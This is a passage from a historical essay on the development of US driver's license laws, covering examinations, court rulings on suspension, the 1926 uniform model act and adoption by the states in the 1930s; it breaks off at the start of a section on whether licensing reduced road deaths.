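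In Massachusetts the highway commission gave the test, while Minnesota allowed local deputy registrars, who handled vehicle registrations, to examine chauffeurs. Deputies without a fixed salary received 50 cents for each person's first examination. If they received nothing for a second attempt, they would have had a reason to be lenient, since failing an applicant could mean unpaid work.

The nearest pass rates from the period are New York's, for chauffeurs in 1910 and for private drivers from 1924. The groups and the tests were too different to compare, but both rates show that a test could turn away many people who would have received a license in a state with no test.

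### Why Massachusetts tested sooner

Massachusetts examined all new drivers from 1920 and Missouri from 1952. No legal obstacle prevented Missouri from testing drivers earlier. In *Swagerty*, Burgess quoted an Illinois opinion that driving a car "requires a degree of scientific knowledge upon which others must rely", and that a legislature may impose conditions on work of this kind. This is close to a complete argument for an examination. Missouri's highest court approved it in 1907, but the legislature did not act on it for 45 years.

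City traffic may have made a driving test more useful, but it was not enough to make a legislature require one. Massachusetts had crowded cities early, but so did Missouri. St. Louis had several thousand cars in daily use by 1911, according to Judge Valliant, who dissented from Blair in the license plate case. Illinois is a stronger counterexample, since it had Chicago yet licensed no private drivers until 1939 and examined none until 1953.

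Rural legislators are another possibility, though the evidence is thin. Missouri's 1903 act clearly favored people with horses. It required motorists to watch especially for wagons driven by women or children, and to stop while a horse-drawn vehicle passed. Legislators who thought this way wanted to slow the car down, and a nine-mile-an-hour limit did that without any test. A generation later, farm families had cars of their own, and their representatives may have disliked sending every son and daughter to town for an examination, but this is conjecture. Neighboring Kansas put a joke into its own 1903 motor law, protecting the right of a "political chauffeur" to drive an "automobilious band-wagon" at any speed he liked, but any reading of it is also conjecture.

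Insurers had a reason to want better drivers because they paid for bad drivers' accidents. Missouri's 1946 law on paying for accidents came before the examination, but it dealt with what happened after a crash, and nothing connects it directly to the 1952 law. The idea that insurers pushed Massachusetts into testing in 1920 is also conjecture.

The example of other states probably had some influence. By 1920 Rhode Island, New Hampshire and Connecticut, which all border Massachusetts, were examining drivers, and New York City had just begun. Missouri also had neighbors that examined drivers, though they started later. Iowa did so from 1932, and by the end of 1939 so did Nebraska, Arkansas, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Kentucky. Missouri waited another thirteen years, even though it had these examples to copy.

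The clearest difference between the two states is that Massachusetts had an agency that could do the work. Its Highway Commission was settling disputes about motor traffic in the early 1900s. A town could set its own speed limits or close a road to cars, but if fifty residents of the state protested, the rule had no force unless the commission approved it after a hearing. From 1907 the commission also had money to examine chauffeurs. When the state decided to test everyone in 1920, it had been running examinations for thirteen years and only needed to expand them.

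Missouri had no such body. County clerks and city officials sold its first licenses, and the Secretary of State kept the later register of cars. The Missouri State Highway Patrol dates only from the 1930s, and it started with positions for ten captains and 115 patrolmen. Missouri's 25-cent license fee would not have paid for examiners either, since Minnesota's deputies got 50 cents for each test.

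A lack of staff can explain only part of the delay, because Missouri could have raised the fee or paid local officials by the test, as Minnesota did. But staffing was a problem when the examination law passed in 1952. The Missouri State Highway Patrol supervised the program, and 35 uniformed officers, some on loan from the Kansas City and St. Louis police, gave the tests for the whole state. The examination had a written part and a driving part, and it reached Cape Girardeau that August, according to the Southeast Missourian's *50 years down the road* (2002). The first 26 civilian examiners reported for duty in July 1955.

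## Maryland and California: the legal basis and the power to take a license away

Missouri's highest court accepted in 1907 that a legislature could set conditions on driving a car. The U.S. Supreme Court took up state motor laws in 1915, in a case about a man who drove into Maryland without registering his car there.

### Hendrick v. Maryland

On July 27, 1910, John T. Hendrick drove his own car from his office in Washington, D.C., into Prince George's County, Maryland. The state's motor vehicle law, then less than four weeks old, required owners to register their cars for $6, $12 or $18, depending on horsepower. It also required every driver to have an operator's license, which cost $2 and which the state could revoke for cause. A justice of the peace fined Hendrick $15 for having no Maryland registration certificate, but nobody charged him with lacking an operator's license.

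The U.S. Supreme Court's official report of *Hendrick v. State of Maryland* (1915) includes the arguments of Hendrick's lawyers that the fees burdened interstate commerce, interfered with a citizen's right to pass through the state, and were really a way to raise revenue. They also claimed discrimination, because Maryland exempted visitors from other states from the usual fees for two seven-day periods a year, if they had obeyed their home state's motor laws and obtained a tag, but excluded residents of the District of Columbia. Maryland's lawyers replied that no other state had a large city so close to the Maryland border.

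The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Hendrick, reasoning that cars were a constant danger to the public and unusually destructive to roads that the state had built at great expense. Until Congress passed its own law, a state could make uniform safety rules for every motor vehicle on its highways, including those from other states. As part of those rules, it could require "the registration of such vehicles and the licensing of their drivers", and charge reasonable fees. Judges could still review whether rules that affected interstate commerce were reasonable, and Congress could override a state's rules. The Court did not decide Hendrick's discrimination claim because he had not shown that he had obeyed the District's motor laws or asked Maryland for a tag.

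Hendrick's offense concerned registration, so the Court could have decided his case without mentioning drivers' licenses. It also had no examination to consider. Federal records date Maryland's first examination to 1910, but the Court's summary of the act mentions only the license fee and the power to revoke. For support, the Court cited Smith v. Alabama, an earlier case about a law that required train engineers to pass an examination and obtain a license. Those engineers were paid and carried the public, but the Court applied the same doctrine to a man driving his own car. It did not discuss the difference, which legislatures and courts in New York and Illinois had treated as important.

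The next year, in Kane v. New Jersey, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had "broadly sustained" the states' power over motor vehicles, and confirmed that this power covered nonresidents too.

### A right or a privilege

The decision in Hendrick rested on the police power, a state's general authority to protect health and safety. It did not settle whether a person had a right to drive.

The argument that driving was a right rested on the street being open to everyone. The Illinois court that struck down Chicago's driver examination in 1904 reasoned this way, as California bicyclists had earlier. *Right or Privilege?* (Pinski 2022), a UCLA dissertation on the history of California's licenses, describes a fight over a bicycle license proposed in San Francisco in 1895. The president of the state's cycling clubs asked why the city should not also license every private carriage on Nob Hill. Courts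 came to treat the bicycle as an ordinary carriage and riding one as a common right. A motorist could argue the same for a car. On this view, the state could limit his speed, as it could limit a horse's, but it would need a good reason to keep him off the road altogether.

The reply was that the public had built the highways and that a careless driver endangered everyone else on them. The state could therefore set conditions for driving and withdraw its permission from anyone who broke them. In *Nulter v. State Road Commission of West Virginia*, the court said that driving was "not a natural right" and that a license was "merely a conditional privilege", not a contract or property.

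California's courts first accepted conditions on paid drivers. Charles Stork, a professional chauffeur without a license, challenged the state's Motor Vehicle Act of 1913 because it required chauffeurs, but not other drivers, to pay for a license. Justice Henshaw ruled against him in 1914, writing that chauffeurs served the public and that their work was dangerous and skilled enough to regulate. The Missouri court had reasoned in much the same way.

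In practice, California required all drivers to have a license from 1917, and it added an examination in 1925. In a series of decisions in the late 1920s and early 1930s, its courts held that all driving was a privilege, going further than the Illinois court of 1904, which had treated only driving for pay as one. Pinski treats Watson v. Division of Motor Vehicles (1931) as the leading California case.

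Both sides could agree that the state might stop an incompetent person from driving, but they disagreed about whether it needed a reason connected with driving to take away a license. If driving is a right, the legislature has to show that a driver is dangerous, or something close to it, to take that right away. If it is a privilege, the legislature can also attach other conditions that serve a legitimate purpose. According to Pinski, California's courts followed the second approach for the rest of the century and allowed the state to suspend the licenses of people who had never broken a traffic rule.

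### Why motor clubs supported suspension

The California legislature passed the first statewide license law in 1905, at the request of the state's Automobile Club. The state later used licenses against some motorists, but the 1905 law covered only chauffeurs and had no provision for suspension. A judge could fine or jail a driver who broke the law, and could impound the car if the driver did not pay the fine.

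Losing a license looked mild compared with losing the car. In 1913 a Los Angeles councilman proposed requiring every driver to have a certificate that the city could take away for reckless driving, and a newspaper pointed out that some other places let the police confiscate the car. Suspension was also easier for motorists to accept than measures that would slow everyone down. The clubs fought strict speed limits and speed governors, devices that cap a car's speed. In 1912 the Los Angeles police chief, C. E. Sebastian, argued that licenses and suspensions would prevent more accidents than the statewide speed limits did. The Automobile Club of Southern California backed his program.

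The clubs had a political reason for this preference. Pedestrians and farmers were hostile to cars, and cities had already banned the earlier steam car. Legislators might restrict all driving if the public blamed the car itself, but if it blamed a few reckless drivers, the state could take only those drivers off the road. In 1916 the Los Angeles Times called "the fool who runs wild at the steering wheel" the car trade's worst enemy. The later theory of the accident-prone driver put the same idea in more scientific terms.

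Pinski considers this a convenient way to avoid the larger problem that ordinary people driving fast on crowded streets would kill others even if nobody was unusually reckless. The clubs' self-interest doesn't prove they were wrong about suspension, and Sebastian agreed with them for his own reasons. But it helps explain why people who opposed most other limits on driving supported a penalty aimed at individuals.

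### Unpaid judgments

In 1929, soon after the model law of 1926 offered the states a common set of suspension rules, California took the first large step toward suspending licenses for reasons other than dangerous driving. It began suspending the license of any driver who did not pay a court judgment for a road accident, two years before North Carolina did the same. If two drivers caused identical collisions, the one who could pay would keep his license and the other would lose it.

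Low-income drivers challenged the rule at once, arguing that it punished people for being unable to pay and had no reasonable connection to road safety. They lost in Watson and again in Escobedo v. Department of Motor Vehicles in 1950. The judges in Nulter answered the complaint about inequality by saying that the Constitution guaranteed equality "of right, not enjoyment". On this view, a law that applied the same rule to rich and poor was equal, even if only the rich could easily comply.

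The better defense of the 1929 rule was that it helped victims get compensated. A court judgment was of no use to an injured person if the driver never paid it, and the threat of suspension gave drivers a reason to pay or to buy insurance. This is a serious argument, but it is about compensation rather than safety. In *Rios v. Cozens* (1972), the California Supreme Court acknowledged that the primary purpose of the state's financial responsibility law was not to keep careless drivers off the road.

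### The limit set in Bell v. Burson

Some states went further and suspended licenses before any court had decided who was at fault. A challenge to Georgia's law reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities. In November 1968, a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000 in damages. Under the Georgia law, an uninsured driver in an accident had to deposit security for the full claim or lose his license and his car's registration.

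Bell asked for a hearing and tried to show that he could not have avoided the accident. The official in charge refused to consider his evidence, because the hearing covered only whether he had been in the accident and whether he had complied with the law or fell under one of its exceptions. A county court then heard the evidence and found him free of fault, but Georgia's Court of Appeals reversed its order, calling fault and innocence "completely irrelevant".

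The Supreme Court ruled for Bell. Brennan wrote in the opinion that once a state has issued a license, keeping it may become "essential in the pursuit of a livelihood". The state therefore could not take it away without due process, the fair procedure that the Fourteenth Amendment requires, whether the law called the license a right or a privilege. The Court also rejected Georgia's claim that fault did not matter, because under the same statute a driver kept his license if a court found him not liable. Before suspending a license, the state had to determine whether there was a reasonable possibility of a judgment against the driver for the amount claimed, but it did not have to hold a full trial on the accident.

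The decision greatly weakened the argument that a state could deny a driver a hearing because a license was a "privilege." It did much less to limit the grounds for suspension. Brennan wrote that Georgia could refuse licenses to all uninsured drivers, and the Court did not forbid suspension for financial reasons. A driver who had lost in court and could not pay the judgment gained little from Bell, because the court had already decided who was at fault.

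Courts soon had to decide how much of a hearing was enough. Utah suspended a woman's license after an official read the accident reports and concluded she might be at fault. In Jennings v. Mahoney (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court said there was "plainly a substantial question" about whether Utah's procedure met the standard in Bell. The next year, the California court in Rios required a hearing before suspension under that state's law. Forty-one years after Watson, it also wrote of "the right to a driver's license".

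### The case for acting quickly

The U.S. Supreme Court gave states more room to act against dangerous drivers. In Dixon v. Love (1977), an Illinois truck driver with repeated traffic offenses relied on Bell to argue that the state owed him a hearing before it revoked his license. Illinois offered a hearing only after revocation, and officials had 20 days to schedule it once a driver asked in writing. The Court accepted this because a hearing beforehand would have left a hazardous driver on the road while he waited.

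Two years later, in Mackey v. Montrym, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that suspended the license of anyone who refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The majority reasoned that a state could give drivers an incentive to take the test. Refusing a test isn't dangerous driving, so the state was already using suspension to pressure drivers, though for a purpose closely tied to keeping drunk drivers off the road. The vote was five to four, with Brennan among the dissenters.

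These cases contain the best argument for broad suspension powers. A fine may mean little to a rich driver, and jail is expensive and harsh. Suspension stops the activity that creates the danger, and the state can reverse it if it has made a mistake. In *Vix v. Brown* (1991), the Ninth Circuit was still quoting the Supreme Court's 1941 statement that states could use "any appropriate means" to ensure that licensed drivers were competent and careful. The argument is weaker when the state suspends a license for something unrelated to competence or care.

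### How the uses multiplied

By the 1990s California could suspend a license for skipping school, graffiti, prostitution or using a firearm. Pinski connects these laws with "broken windows" policing, which rests on the theory that tolerating small, visible offenses leads to serious crime. The state also suspended licenses for failing to appear in court, unpaid traffic fines and overdue child support. Congress pushed states to suspend licenses for overdue child support, and those that did not risked losing federal money. Unlike most other suspensions, these followed automatically from nonpayment, without a judge considering the parent's circumstances.

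Pinski attributes the growth to people's increasing dependence on driving. The more a person needs a license, the stronger the threat of taking it away, and legislatures can use a strong threat for many purposes. Californians registered 7,890 cars in 1905 and more than 1.9 million three decades later. Homes and jobs spread out along the roads, and walking and transit became slower or more dangerous. The license also became the usual proof of identity, so a person without one could have trouble renting an apartment or opening a bank account.

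In the early years, the threat of losing a license was weak. The state's motor vehicle department estimated in 1935 that 350,000 Californians were driving without a license or with an expired one, and the highway patrol had long let such drivers off with a warning. The patrol's chief, E. Raymond Cato, complained that the state could revoke a dangerous driver's license but could not take his car, so the man would keep driving until an officer happened to stop him for something else.

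Dependence on the car does not explain the timing by itself. The rule on unpaid judgments dates from 1929, when officials could barely get drivers to renew their licenses, and the many new grounds for suspension in the 1990s came long after most adults needed to drive. By 1931 the courts were treating driving as a privilege, which removed the legal obstacle to suspending licenses on such grounds. A practical obstacle remained, because a clerk in one office could not easily find out what a person owed to another office. Shared computer records began to solve that problem in the late 1960s, and after that a legislature could easily add a new ground for suspension.

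### Who bore the burden, and the law of 2017

Pinski argues that California ended up with two systems. Most drivers take a test, renew their licenses and rarely think about them again. A minority, mostly people who can't pay what the state says they owe, face suspensions, fees and sometimes jail. People who lose their licenses over a debt may also lose the job they need to pay it off. If they drive to work anyway and the police stop them, they face new penalties.

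She also argues that this second system falls most heavily on Black and other minority drivers. Research she cites, including a 2016 study by Bingham and colleagues, found that police stop minority and low-income drivers disproportionately and that suspensions are more common among minority drivers. Her own figures from California's motor vehicle department, for 2013 to 2019, are statewide totals by reason for suspension, so they show how often the state suspended licenses over debts but not the race or income of the drivers. Her claim about unequal burden therefore depends on the other studies and on the fairly safe inference that a penalty for not paying will mostly affect people with little money.

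Supporters of these suspensions could answer that the debts were real. Child support is owed to a child, and when letters and court orders have failed, losing a license may get a parent who has the money to pay. Suspension is also milder than jail, the traditional alternative. But an automatic suspension also applies to parents who can't pay because they have lost their jobs, and it makes them less likely to pay.

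In 2016 low-income drivers, represented by nonprofit law firms, sued the California Department of Motor Vehicles over suspensions for unpaid fines, raising much the same objections that the courts had rejected in 1931. This time the legislature acted, and in 2017 it passed Assembly Bill 103, which ended license suspensions for unpaid traffic fines. The unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, had drawn national attention to policing and to the fines that courts imposed on poor residents. Pinski adds that almost every voter drives and has broken a traffic rule, so people could easily imagine getting a ticket they couldn't afford. Parents behind on child support attracted less sympathy, and when she finished her study in 2022 California was still suspending licenses for reasons unrelated to driving.

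## The model license law of 1926

In the mid-1920s a motorist could usually drive his own car in another state for a limited period, from fifteen days to six months, without getting a license there. Eight states didn't require licenses, seventeen required them only of chauffeurs, and eighteen required them of private drivers too. These counts come from notes in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Final Text of Uniform Vehicle Code* (1926), a set of model laws for the states to adopt. The notes aren't entirely reliable. They list Missouri among the states that licensed all drivers, probably because of its "registered operators", and omit the permits that North Carolina had required of paid drivers since 1925.

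Attempts at common rules began before 1926. In 1915 Maine's legislature authorized the governor to send three commissioners to discuss uniform license laws with ten other northeastern states, according to *The Administration of the Driver's License Law in Iowa* (1942). In 1920 the Joint Committee on Uniform Vehicle Laws, made up of road, motoring and manufacturing interests, circulated a model traffic law, the *Proposed Uniform Vehicle Law*, and asked readers to get its provisions into their states' laws.

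### Hoover's conference

Herbert Hoover called the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in 1924. Eight committees reported before it met that December, and the one on traffic control recommended a uniform license law, a minimum age and an adequate way to find out whether an applicant could drive. *How America Is Dealing with the Careless Driver*, a 1925 article in the British magazine The Spectator, quotes Hoover as saying, "The reckless driver is the kernel of the present accident problem." California's motor clubs had been arguing the same thing for a decade.

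Ten associations, none of which specifically represented pedestrians, helped the Commerce Department organize and pay for the conference. They were the American Automobile Association, the car makers' National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Safety Council, the National Research Council, two insurance groups, and the associations of the steam railways, the electric railways and the taxicab owners.

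The backers had practical reasons to want better drivers. Insurers paid for accidents, trains hit cars at crossings, and streetcars shared the streets with cars. Car makers argued that fear of accidents put off more buyers than a license would. The legislative draftsman, J. Allen Davis, was a lawyer for the Automobile Club of Southern California, which in 1912 had supported suspending licenses.

The conference opposed a federal traffic law and wanted the states to pass identical laws instead. Davis's committee first wrote a single motor vehicle act. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body that drafts model statutes, recommended dividing it. The final code had separate acts on registration, theft, driver's licenses and the rules of the road, so a legislature could pass one without the others. Nearly 1,000 delegates, including official representatives from 43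 states, considered the drafts in March 1926, and the American Bar Association endorsed the result.

### Who needed a license

The license act was the third of the four acts. The conference's explanatory pamphlet, *Licensing Operators and Chauffeurs* (Stark, 1929), went through it section by section and gave the reasons for most of its provisions.

The act required anyone driving a motor vehicle on a public highway to have a license as an operator or a chauffeur. It defined a chauffeur as anyone employed mainly to drive, or anyone driving a vehicle that carried the public or its goods. This would have settled some of the cases that had troubled New York's courts. For example, the gas company employee who drove around looking for faults would have been an operator, because driving was not the main purpose of his job.

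The act kept a few special rules for chauffeurs. Their licenses carried a photograph, because Stark thought a chauffeur was less likely than a car owner to have a permanent address. Only chauffeurs who drove public vehicles had to wear a badge. New York had required every chauffeur to wear one, but the conference thought this would be a hardship for employees who also had other important duties.

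People temporarily driving road rollers, farm tractors and similar machinery on the highway needed no license. Stark's reasons were that a tractor driver had little opportunity to commit the violations that endangered other people, and that passing a test in a car would not show that a person could handle the machine. The exemption did not cover a farmer's car or truck. Members of the armed forces were also exempt when they drove official vehicles with a military permit, because the states could not interfere with federal operations.

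### Visitors and learners

Under the act's reciprocity rule, a visitor over sixteen who carried a valid license from his home state could drive without taking another test. A visitor from a state without licenses could drive for up to thirty days a year, but only in his own car, with its home plates and registration card. The conference added this last condition to stop people from claiming to be visitors and driving local cars without a license.

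Stark admitted that the thirty-day allowance would let in some people who could not have passed an examination. He thought the convenience of free travel was worth the risk, which would shrink as more states adopted licensing. But the rule also let in people whose home states had licensed them without a test, and they had no thirty-day limit. A beginner from Oregon, which issued licenses without an examination, could drive for as long as he remained a nonresident, while a careful driver from Kansas, which did not issue licenses, could drive for only a month.

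The act was stricter about new residents. They could exchange an out-of-state license for a local one without a test only if the issuing state's law required both a license and an examination.

A state could also withdraw a nonresident's right to drive for any reason that would justify suspending a resident's license, and could send the nonresident's home state a record of his conviction. The home state could then suspend or revoke his license as if he had committed the offense there.

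Most beginners had to practice on public roads, so the act let the state issue a sixty-day instruction permit. The learner had to have a licensed driver in the next seat and nobody else in the car. The state could refuse a permit to anyone it considered unfit to learn.

### The examination and the examiners

In 1924 the conference had recommended that every applicant show fitness and knowledge of the law, and prove the ability to drive in an actual demonstration. The act of 1926 was vaguer, telling the state to examine an applicant's "physical and mental qualifications" to drive safely and leaving the details to the motor vehicle department. A state could probably have satisfied that wording without a road test. Stark still insisted that a license was more than a way of registering drivers, and that applicants had to prove they knew the rules and could handle a car.

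The department had a good deal of discretion over disabilities. Stark wrote that greater alertness could make up for a missing limb or poor hearing, so the conference decided not to exclude everyone with such a disability. But a person who could not understand road signs in English could not get a license, whereas New York had provided interpreters for its foreign chauffeurs in 1910.

The conference wanted state officers to give the tests to keep standards uniform. It feared that local examiners would give in to pressure or favor people they knew. But the act let the state appoint sheriffs, police chiefs and town marshals as examiners, because large states and small departments might have no one else. These local examiners had to send the department a written report and a recommendation, so the state made the final decision.

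Practice fell short of this. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Uniform Traffic Laws*, a booklet promoting the code, reported that 21 states and the District of Columbia examined all new drivers by about 1932. In six of the licensing states, local officials gave the tests with little or no state supervision.

According to the same booklet, about 25 percent of applicants failed the first time. Half of them did not know the traffic laws well enough, and the rest could not drive with reasonable safety. Only about 3 percent never passed, so a test kept few people off the road permanently, and most of its value must have come from making applicants study and practice. New Jersey gave a road test and a written test of about ten questions. Its eye test alone turned away 4,832 people in one year, although it required only 30 percent of normal vision.

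Maryland's motor vehicle commissioner mentioned in the booklet that his state had adopted its oral, eye and driving tests only twelve years earlier, or around 1920, but federal records date Maryland's first examination to 1910. Maryland may have had a simpler test in between, or its law may have allowed an examination long before the state held one, as happened in North Carolina.

### Records, suspension and revocation

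The act required the state to file every application, index it by name and number, and keep a list of refusals, suspensions and revocations. Courts had to report traffic convictions to the motor vehicle department. Stark wanted each driver's accidents and convictions visible at a glance. Otherwise a driver could collect convictions in several courts without any official noticing the pattern.

The department had to revoke a license after a conviction for any of six kinds of offense:

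- manslaughter with a motor vehicle
- driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs
- lying under oath to the department
- a felony committed with a motor vehicle
- three reckless driving charges within a year
- leaving an accident in which somebody was hurt or killed

Stark explained that automatic revocation protected judges and officials from an offender's friends who wanted an exception. For other offenses, a judge could only recommend a suspension, because the conference thought one department should decide all such cases.

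The department could also suspend a license before any conviction or hearing if it had reason to believe that a driver was dangerous. It then had to offer him a hearing in his home county. Stark argued that an obviously guilty driver could otherwise keep driving until his trial. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted much the same argument in 1977, when it allowed Illinois to hold the hearing after revoking a license.

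A suspension could last at most a year, and a revocation had to last at least a year. A person who drove during either one faced at least two days in jail, and the department had to extend the original suspension or revocation by an equal period. Nearly all the grounds for suspension or revocation concerned driving. They did not include failing to pay a court judgment, for which California began suspending licenses three years later.

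### The waiver for existing drivers

The act's examination was for people who had not yet started driving. The act offered legislatures two versions of a waiver for existing drivers.

Under the model law, a state that already licensed drivers could issue a new license without a test to anyone old enough who held a valid license under its earlier law, even if that law had not required an examination. Washington, which had licensed drivers since 1921 without testing them, could have given all of them new licenses this way.

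In a state that had never licensed drivers, people had three months after the section took effect to apply. An applicant had to be old enough and give satisfactory evidence that he had driven in the state "in a satisfactory manner" for at least one year. Both versions left the waiver to the department's discretion, but Stark wrote that the conference intended departments to grant it. Only people who began driving after the law took effect had to pass a test.

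Stark argued that an examination would be a hardship for the many people who had been driving successfully and safely for a long time. It would also cause "much resentment", and even a simple test would be a great burden and expense for the state.

The cost of testing was a serious problem. The conference estimated that about 35 million people drove the country's 25.8 million vehicles in 1931, or 1.36 drivers per vehicle. By that ratio, Iowa, with 788,675 vehicles in 1930, had about 1.07 million drivers. An examiner who gave five road tests an hour, the pace New York settled on, could give about 10,000 in a year of 2,000 working hours. Iowa would have needed more than a hundred examiners to test every driver within a year, not counting second attempts. Missouri had 35 examiners when it began testing new drivers in 1952.

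The hardship argument is reasonable for a person who had driven safely for ten years, but the act required only one year, and a year without an accident is weak evidence of skill. The conference's figures for 1931 imply about three injuries for every hundred drivers, so a driver three times as dangerous as the average would have had about a 90 percent chance of going a year without hurting anyone. A state without licenses also could not easily check an applicant's claims, because it had no file of drivers and their convictions, and North Carolina ended up taking the applicant's word.

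The effect of the waiver depended on how quickly new drivers replaced the old ones. Suppose that every existing driver gets a license without a test, that a share *d* of all drivers stops driving each year, and that the total number of drivers grows at a yearly rate *g*. After *t* years, (1 − *d*)^*t* of the original drivers are left, while the total has grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*t*. Everyone else has passed a test, so the tested share is:

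1 − ((1 − *d*)/(1 + *g*))^*t*

If *d* and *g* are both 3 percent, the results are as follows.

| Years after the law | Share of drivers who have passed a test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 30 | 83% |

These rates are illustrative, not estimates for any state. The tested share rises more slowly when growth is slower. Vehicle registrations in Iowa rose by only about 1.3 percent a year from 1930 to 1940, and at that rate, with the same *d*, the tested share after ten years is 35 percent instead of 45. The formula also assumes that tested and untested drivers are equally likely to stop driving. The untested drivers were probably older on average, so they may have stopped somewhat sooner than the formula implies.

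At the rates in the table, a state would test about 6 percent as many people in the first year as it would by testing everyone. Iowa could have managed with six or seven examiners. But for a decade, most drivers on the road would never have taken a test.

The act did not require the state to test these drivers later. An operator's license remained valid until the state suspended or revoked it. The state could replace all licenses at most once every three years, and had to do so without a test unless it doubted that a particular driver was qualified. Utah had the same problem with licenses marked "Good Until Revoked". In an undated newspaper notice, the Utah State Tax Commission, which ran the license division, urged holders of these licenses to take the test voluntarily and told them not to feel lucky to have avoided it. North Carolina abandoned the waiver and began re-examining its drivers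 after 1947.

### Opposition in Indiana and elsewhere

In June 1924, six months before Hoover's conference met, Mayor Lew Shank of Indianapolis said he would ask the Indiana legislature to require an examination of every driver. He also wanted the state to be able to revoke a driver's license and impound the car if the driver's negligence caused an accident, according to Weekly View's *100 Years Ago* (2024), a column of old newspaper items.

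The directors of the Hoosier Motor Club, in the same city, unanimously opposed the idea. Their secretary-manager, Todd Stoops, said that October that a license law would be "an indirect tax on motorists" and would not eliminate accidents. The state automobile association received protests by mail. Some states charged $2 for a license, and a similar fee in Indiana, which had about a million drivers, would have raised about $2 million. Another item in Weekly View's *100 Years Ago* records that the club proposed letting judges suspend a motorist's "automobile license" instead.

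The club had a point about the money, since some states did use license fees for general purposes. Its point about accidents was weaker, because a law that prevents only some accidents can still be worth having. Its substitute had a more basic flaw, because Indiana licensed only chauffeurs, so a private motorist's "automobile license" was presumably his car's registration. Suspending that would penalize anyone who shared the car, while the offender could borrow another. North Carolina had the same problem with its 1909 law.

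Motor clubs disagreed about licenses. California's clubs had supported them for years when the Indianapolis club came out against them, and the American Automobile Association was helping to fund Hoover's conference that same year. Indiana passed a license law in 1929, but about three years later the conference still grouped the state with the Midwestern states that had no license or a substandard one.

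*Uniform Traffic Laws* lists other objections the conference had met around the country, with its replies. The conference told those who called the fee a tax that motorists in states without licenses already paid more, through accidents and higher insurance rates. This holds only if licensing reduced accidents, and the conference's evidence for that was a comparison of death rates between very different groups of states. The conference also advised states to set the fee no higher than the cost of running the system.

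Some people in the motor trade feared that licenses would hurt car sales. The conference replied that registrations had on the whole grown faster in states with license laws, but its own figures only partly support this. From 1920 to 1931 registrations rose by 222 percent in the northeastern states with standard license laws, 157 percent in a group of Midwestern states without them, and 229 percent in a group of southern states that did not license drivers. Sales evidently depended much more on other things than on license laws.

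Others worried about giving so much power to one motor vehicle commissioner. The conference replied that drivers rarely appealed to the courts and rarely won, which it took as a sign that the commissioners' decisions were fair. It could equally mean that appeals were expensive or that judges were reluctant to overrule officials. Farm families objected that the minimum age would stop their children from driving to school, and the conference was willing to allow restricted junior licenses to solve this.

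### Iowa, North Carolina and Georgia

Iowa had required licenses of chauffeurs since 1919. A bill to license all drivers failed in 1921, and another, by Senator Shaff, failed in 1923. In 1927 Shaff introduced the model act almost word for word, and the Senate defeated it 21 to 16. Two years later the governor recommended the model act by name. A license bill then passed the Senate, 27 to 17, but died in a House committee.

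Iowa passed a license law in 1931, by 37 to 6 in the Senate and 81 to 16 in the House. As *The Administration of the Driver's License Law in Iowa* describes it, the law followed the model closely. It exempted farm tractors, gave visitors from states without licenses thirty days, and repeated the model's wording on the examination. For the first three months, the state could waive the test for existing drivers. The main change from the model was a lower minimum age.

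North Carolina's Uniform Driver's License Act of 1935 took its limit on suspensions and its waiver for existing drivers from the model law. According to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources, Senator Carroll Weathers sponsored the bill in response to more than 1,000 deaths on the state's highways in the thirty years since cars had arrived. That total seems far too low, given 33,500 road deaths nationwide in 1931 alone, and may be the figure for a single year.

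Georgia followed in 1937. Governor Eurith Rivers introduced the bill and received the first license. Only new drivers had to take an examination, as Past Tense GA notes. Everyone else could pick up a form at a police station, a sheriff's office or a gas station. The license cost $1 for the head of a family, 50 cents for the next person and 25 cents for a minor.

### Why so many states acted in the 1930s

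Federal records show 8 states adopting license laws in the 1920s and 23 in the 1930s, or 24 with Missouri's date corrected to 1937. The usual explanation is the number of road deaths, and Iowa's history supports it. The state's road deaths rose from 261 in 1925 to 619 in 1930, and a legislature that had rejected the model act in 1927 passed a similar law by a large majority in 1931. The national figures fit this explanation less well, because deaths rose much faster in the 1920s, when few states acted, than in the 1930s. Legislatures may have responded only once deaths were very high, or after other measures had failed.

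The model act saved legislators the work of writing a law, and it helps explain why the later laws resembled each other. It does not explain the timing by itself, since Iowa had the full text in 1927 and voted it down. The waiver does not explain the timing by itself either. Exempting everybody who already drove, and who could vote, must have made a license law easier to pass, but the bill that failed in 1927 presumably contained the same waiver.

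Organized campaigning probably mattered too. In 1926 the conference asked its delegates to form committees in their own states to promote the code. Delaware adopted it in 1929, and the governor credited the work of safety groups, car dealers and officials. William Stevens, Iowa's superintendent of motor vehicles, said his state had acted mainly because of the results in states that had licensed drivers for several years. The conference had been publicizing those results, so its campaign could succeed even if the comparisons behind it were poor.

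The federal government encouraged states to pass license laws but did not compel them. In a May 1934 letter printed by the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1934), President Roosevelt wrote that traffic accidents were said to cost more each year than the public schools. Six states passed license laws in 1935, but this is weak evidence that the letter had any effect, because most legislatures then met only in odd-numbered years.

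States were also better able to run a license system. In 1926 only nine had a commissioner or registrar whose job was motor vehicles. In twenty the Secretary of State did the work, and in Montana the warden of the state penitentiary did. By about 1932, nineteen states had a commissioner or registrar. License laws may have created some of these offices, but an existing office with staff and files made the next law easier to carry out.

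The Depression gave states a reason to look for new fees. Revenue is a good explanation for licensing in Montana, which used license money to pay for its highway patrol. It is a poor explanation in states that charged 25 cents, because little would be left after printing and filing the licenses.

The reciprocity rule could have added pressure, because drivers from a state without licenses could drive for only thirty days a year in a state that had adopted the model act. Any such pressure worked slowly. Virginia did not require permits until July 1932, fifteen years after neighboring West Virginia, according to Virginia Living's *When All Drivers Were Reckless*. Iowa remains the best evidence, because the same kind of bill came up there repeatedly. Between its defeat in 1927 and the 1931 vote, the bill changed little, while the death toll rose and other states gained experience with licensing.

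## Whether licensing reduced deaths

The campaign for license laws relied heavily on one statistical comparison by the National Safety Council. The comparison seemed to show that states with driving examinations and well-run license departments had cut their road deaths by almost a third.

### The National Safety Council comparison

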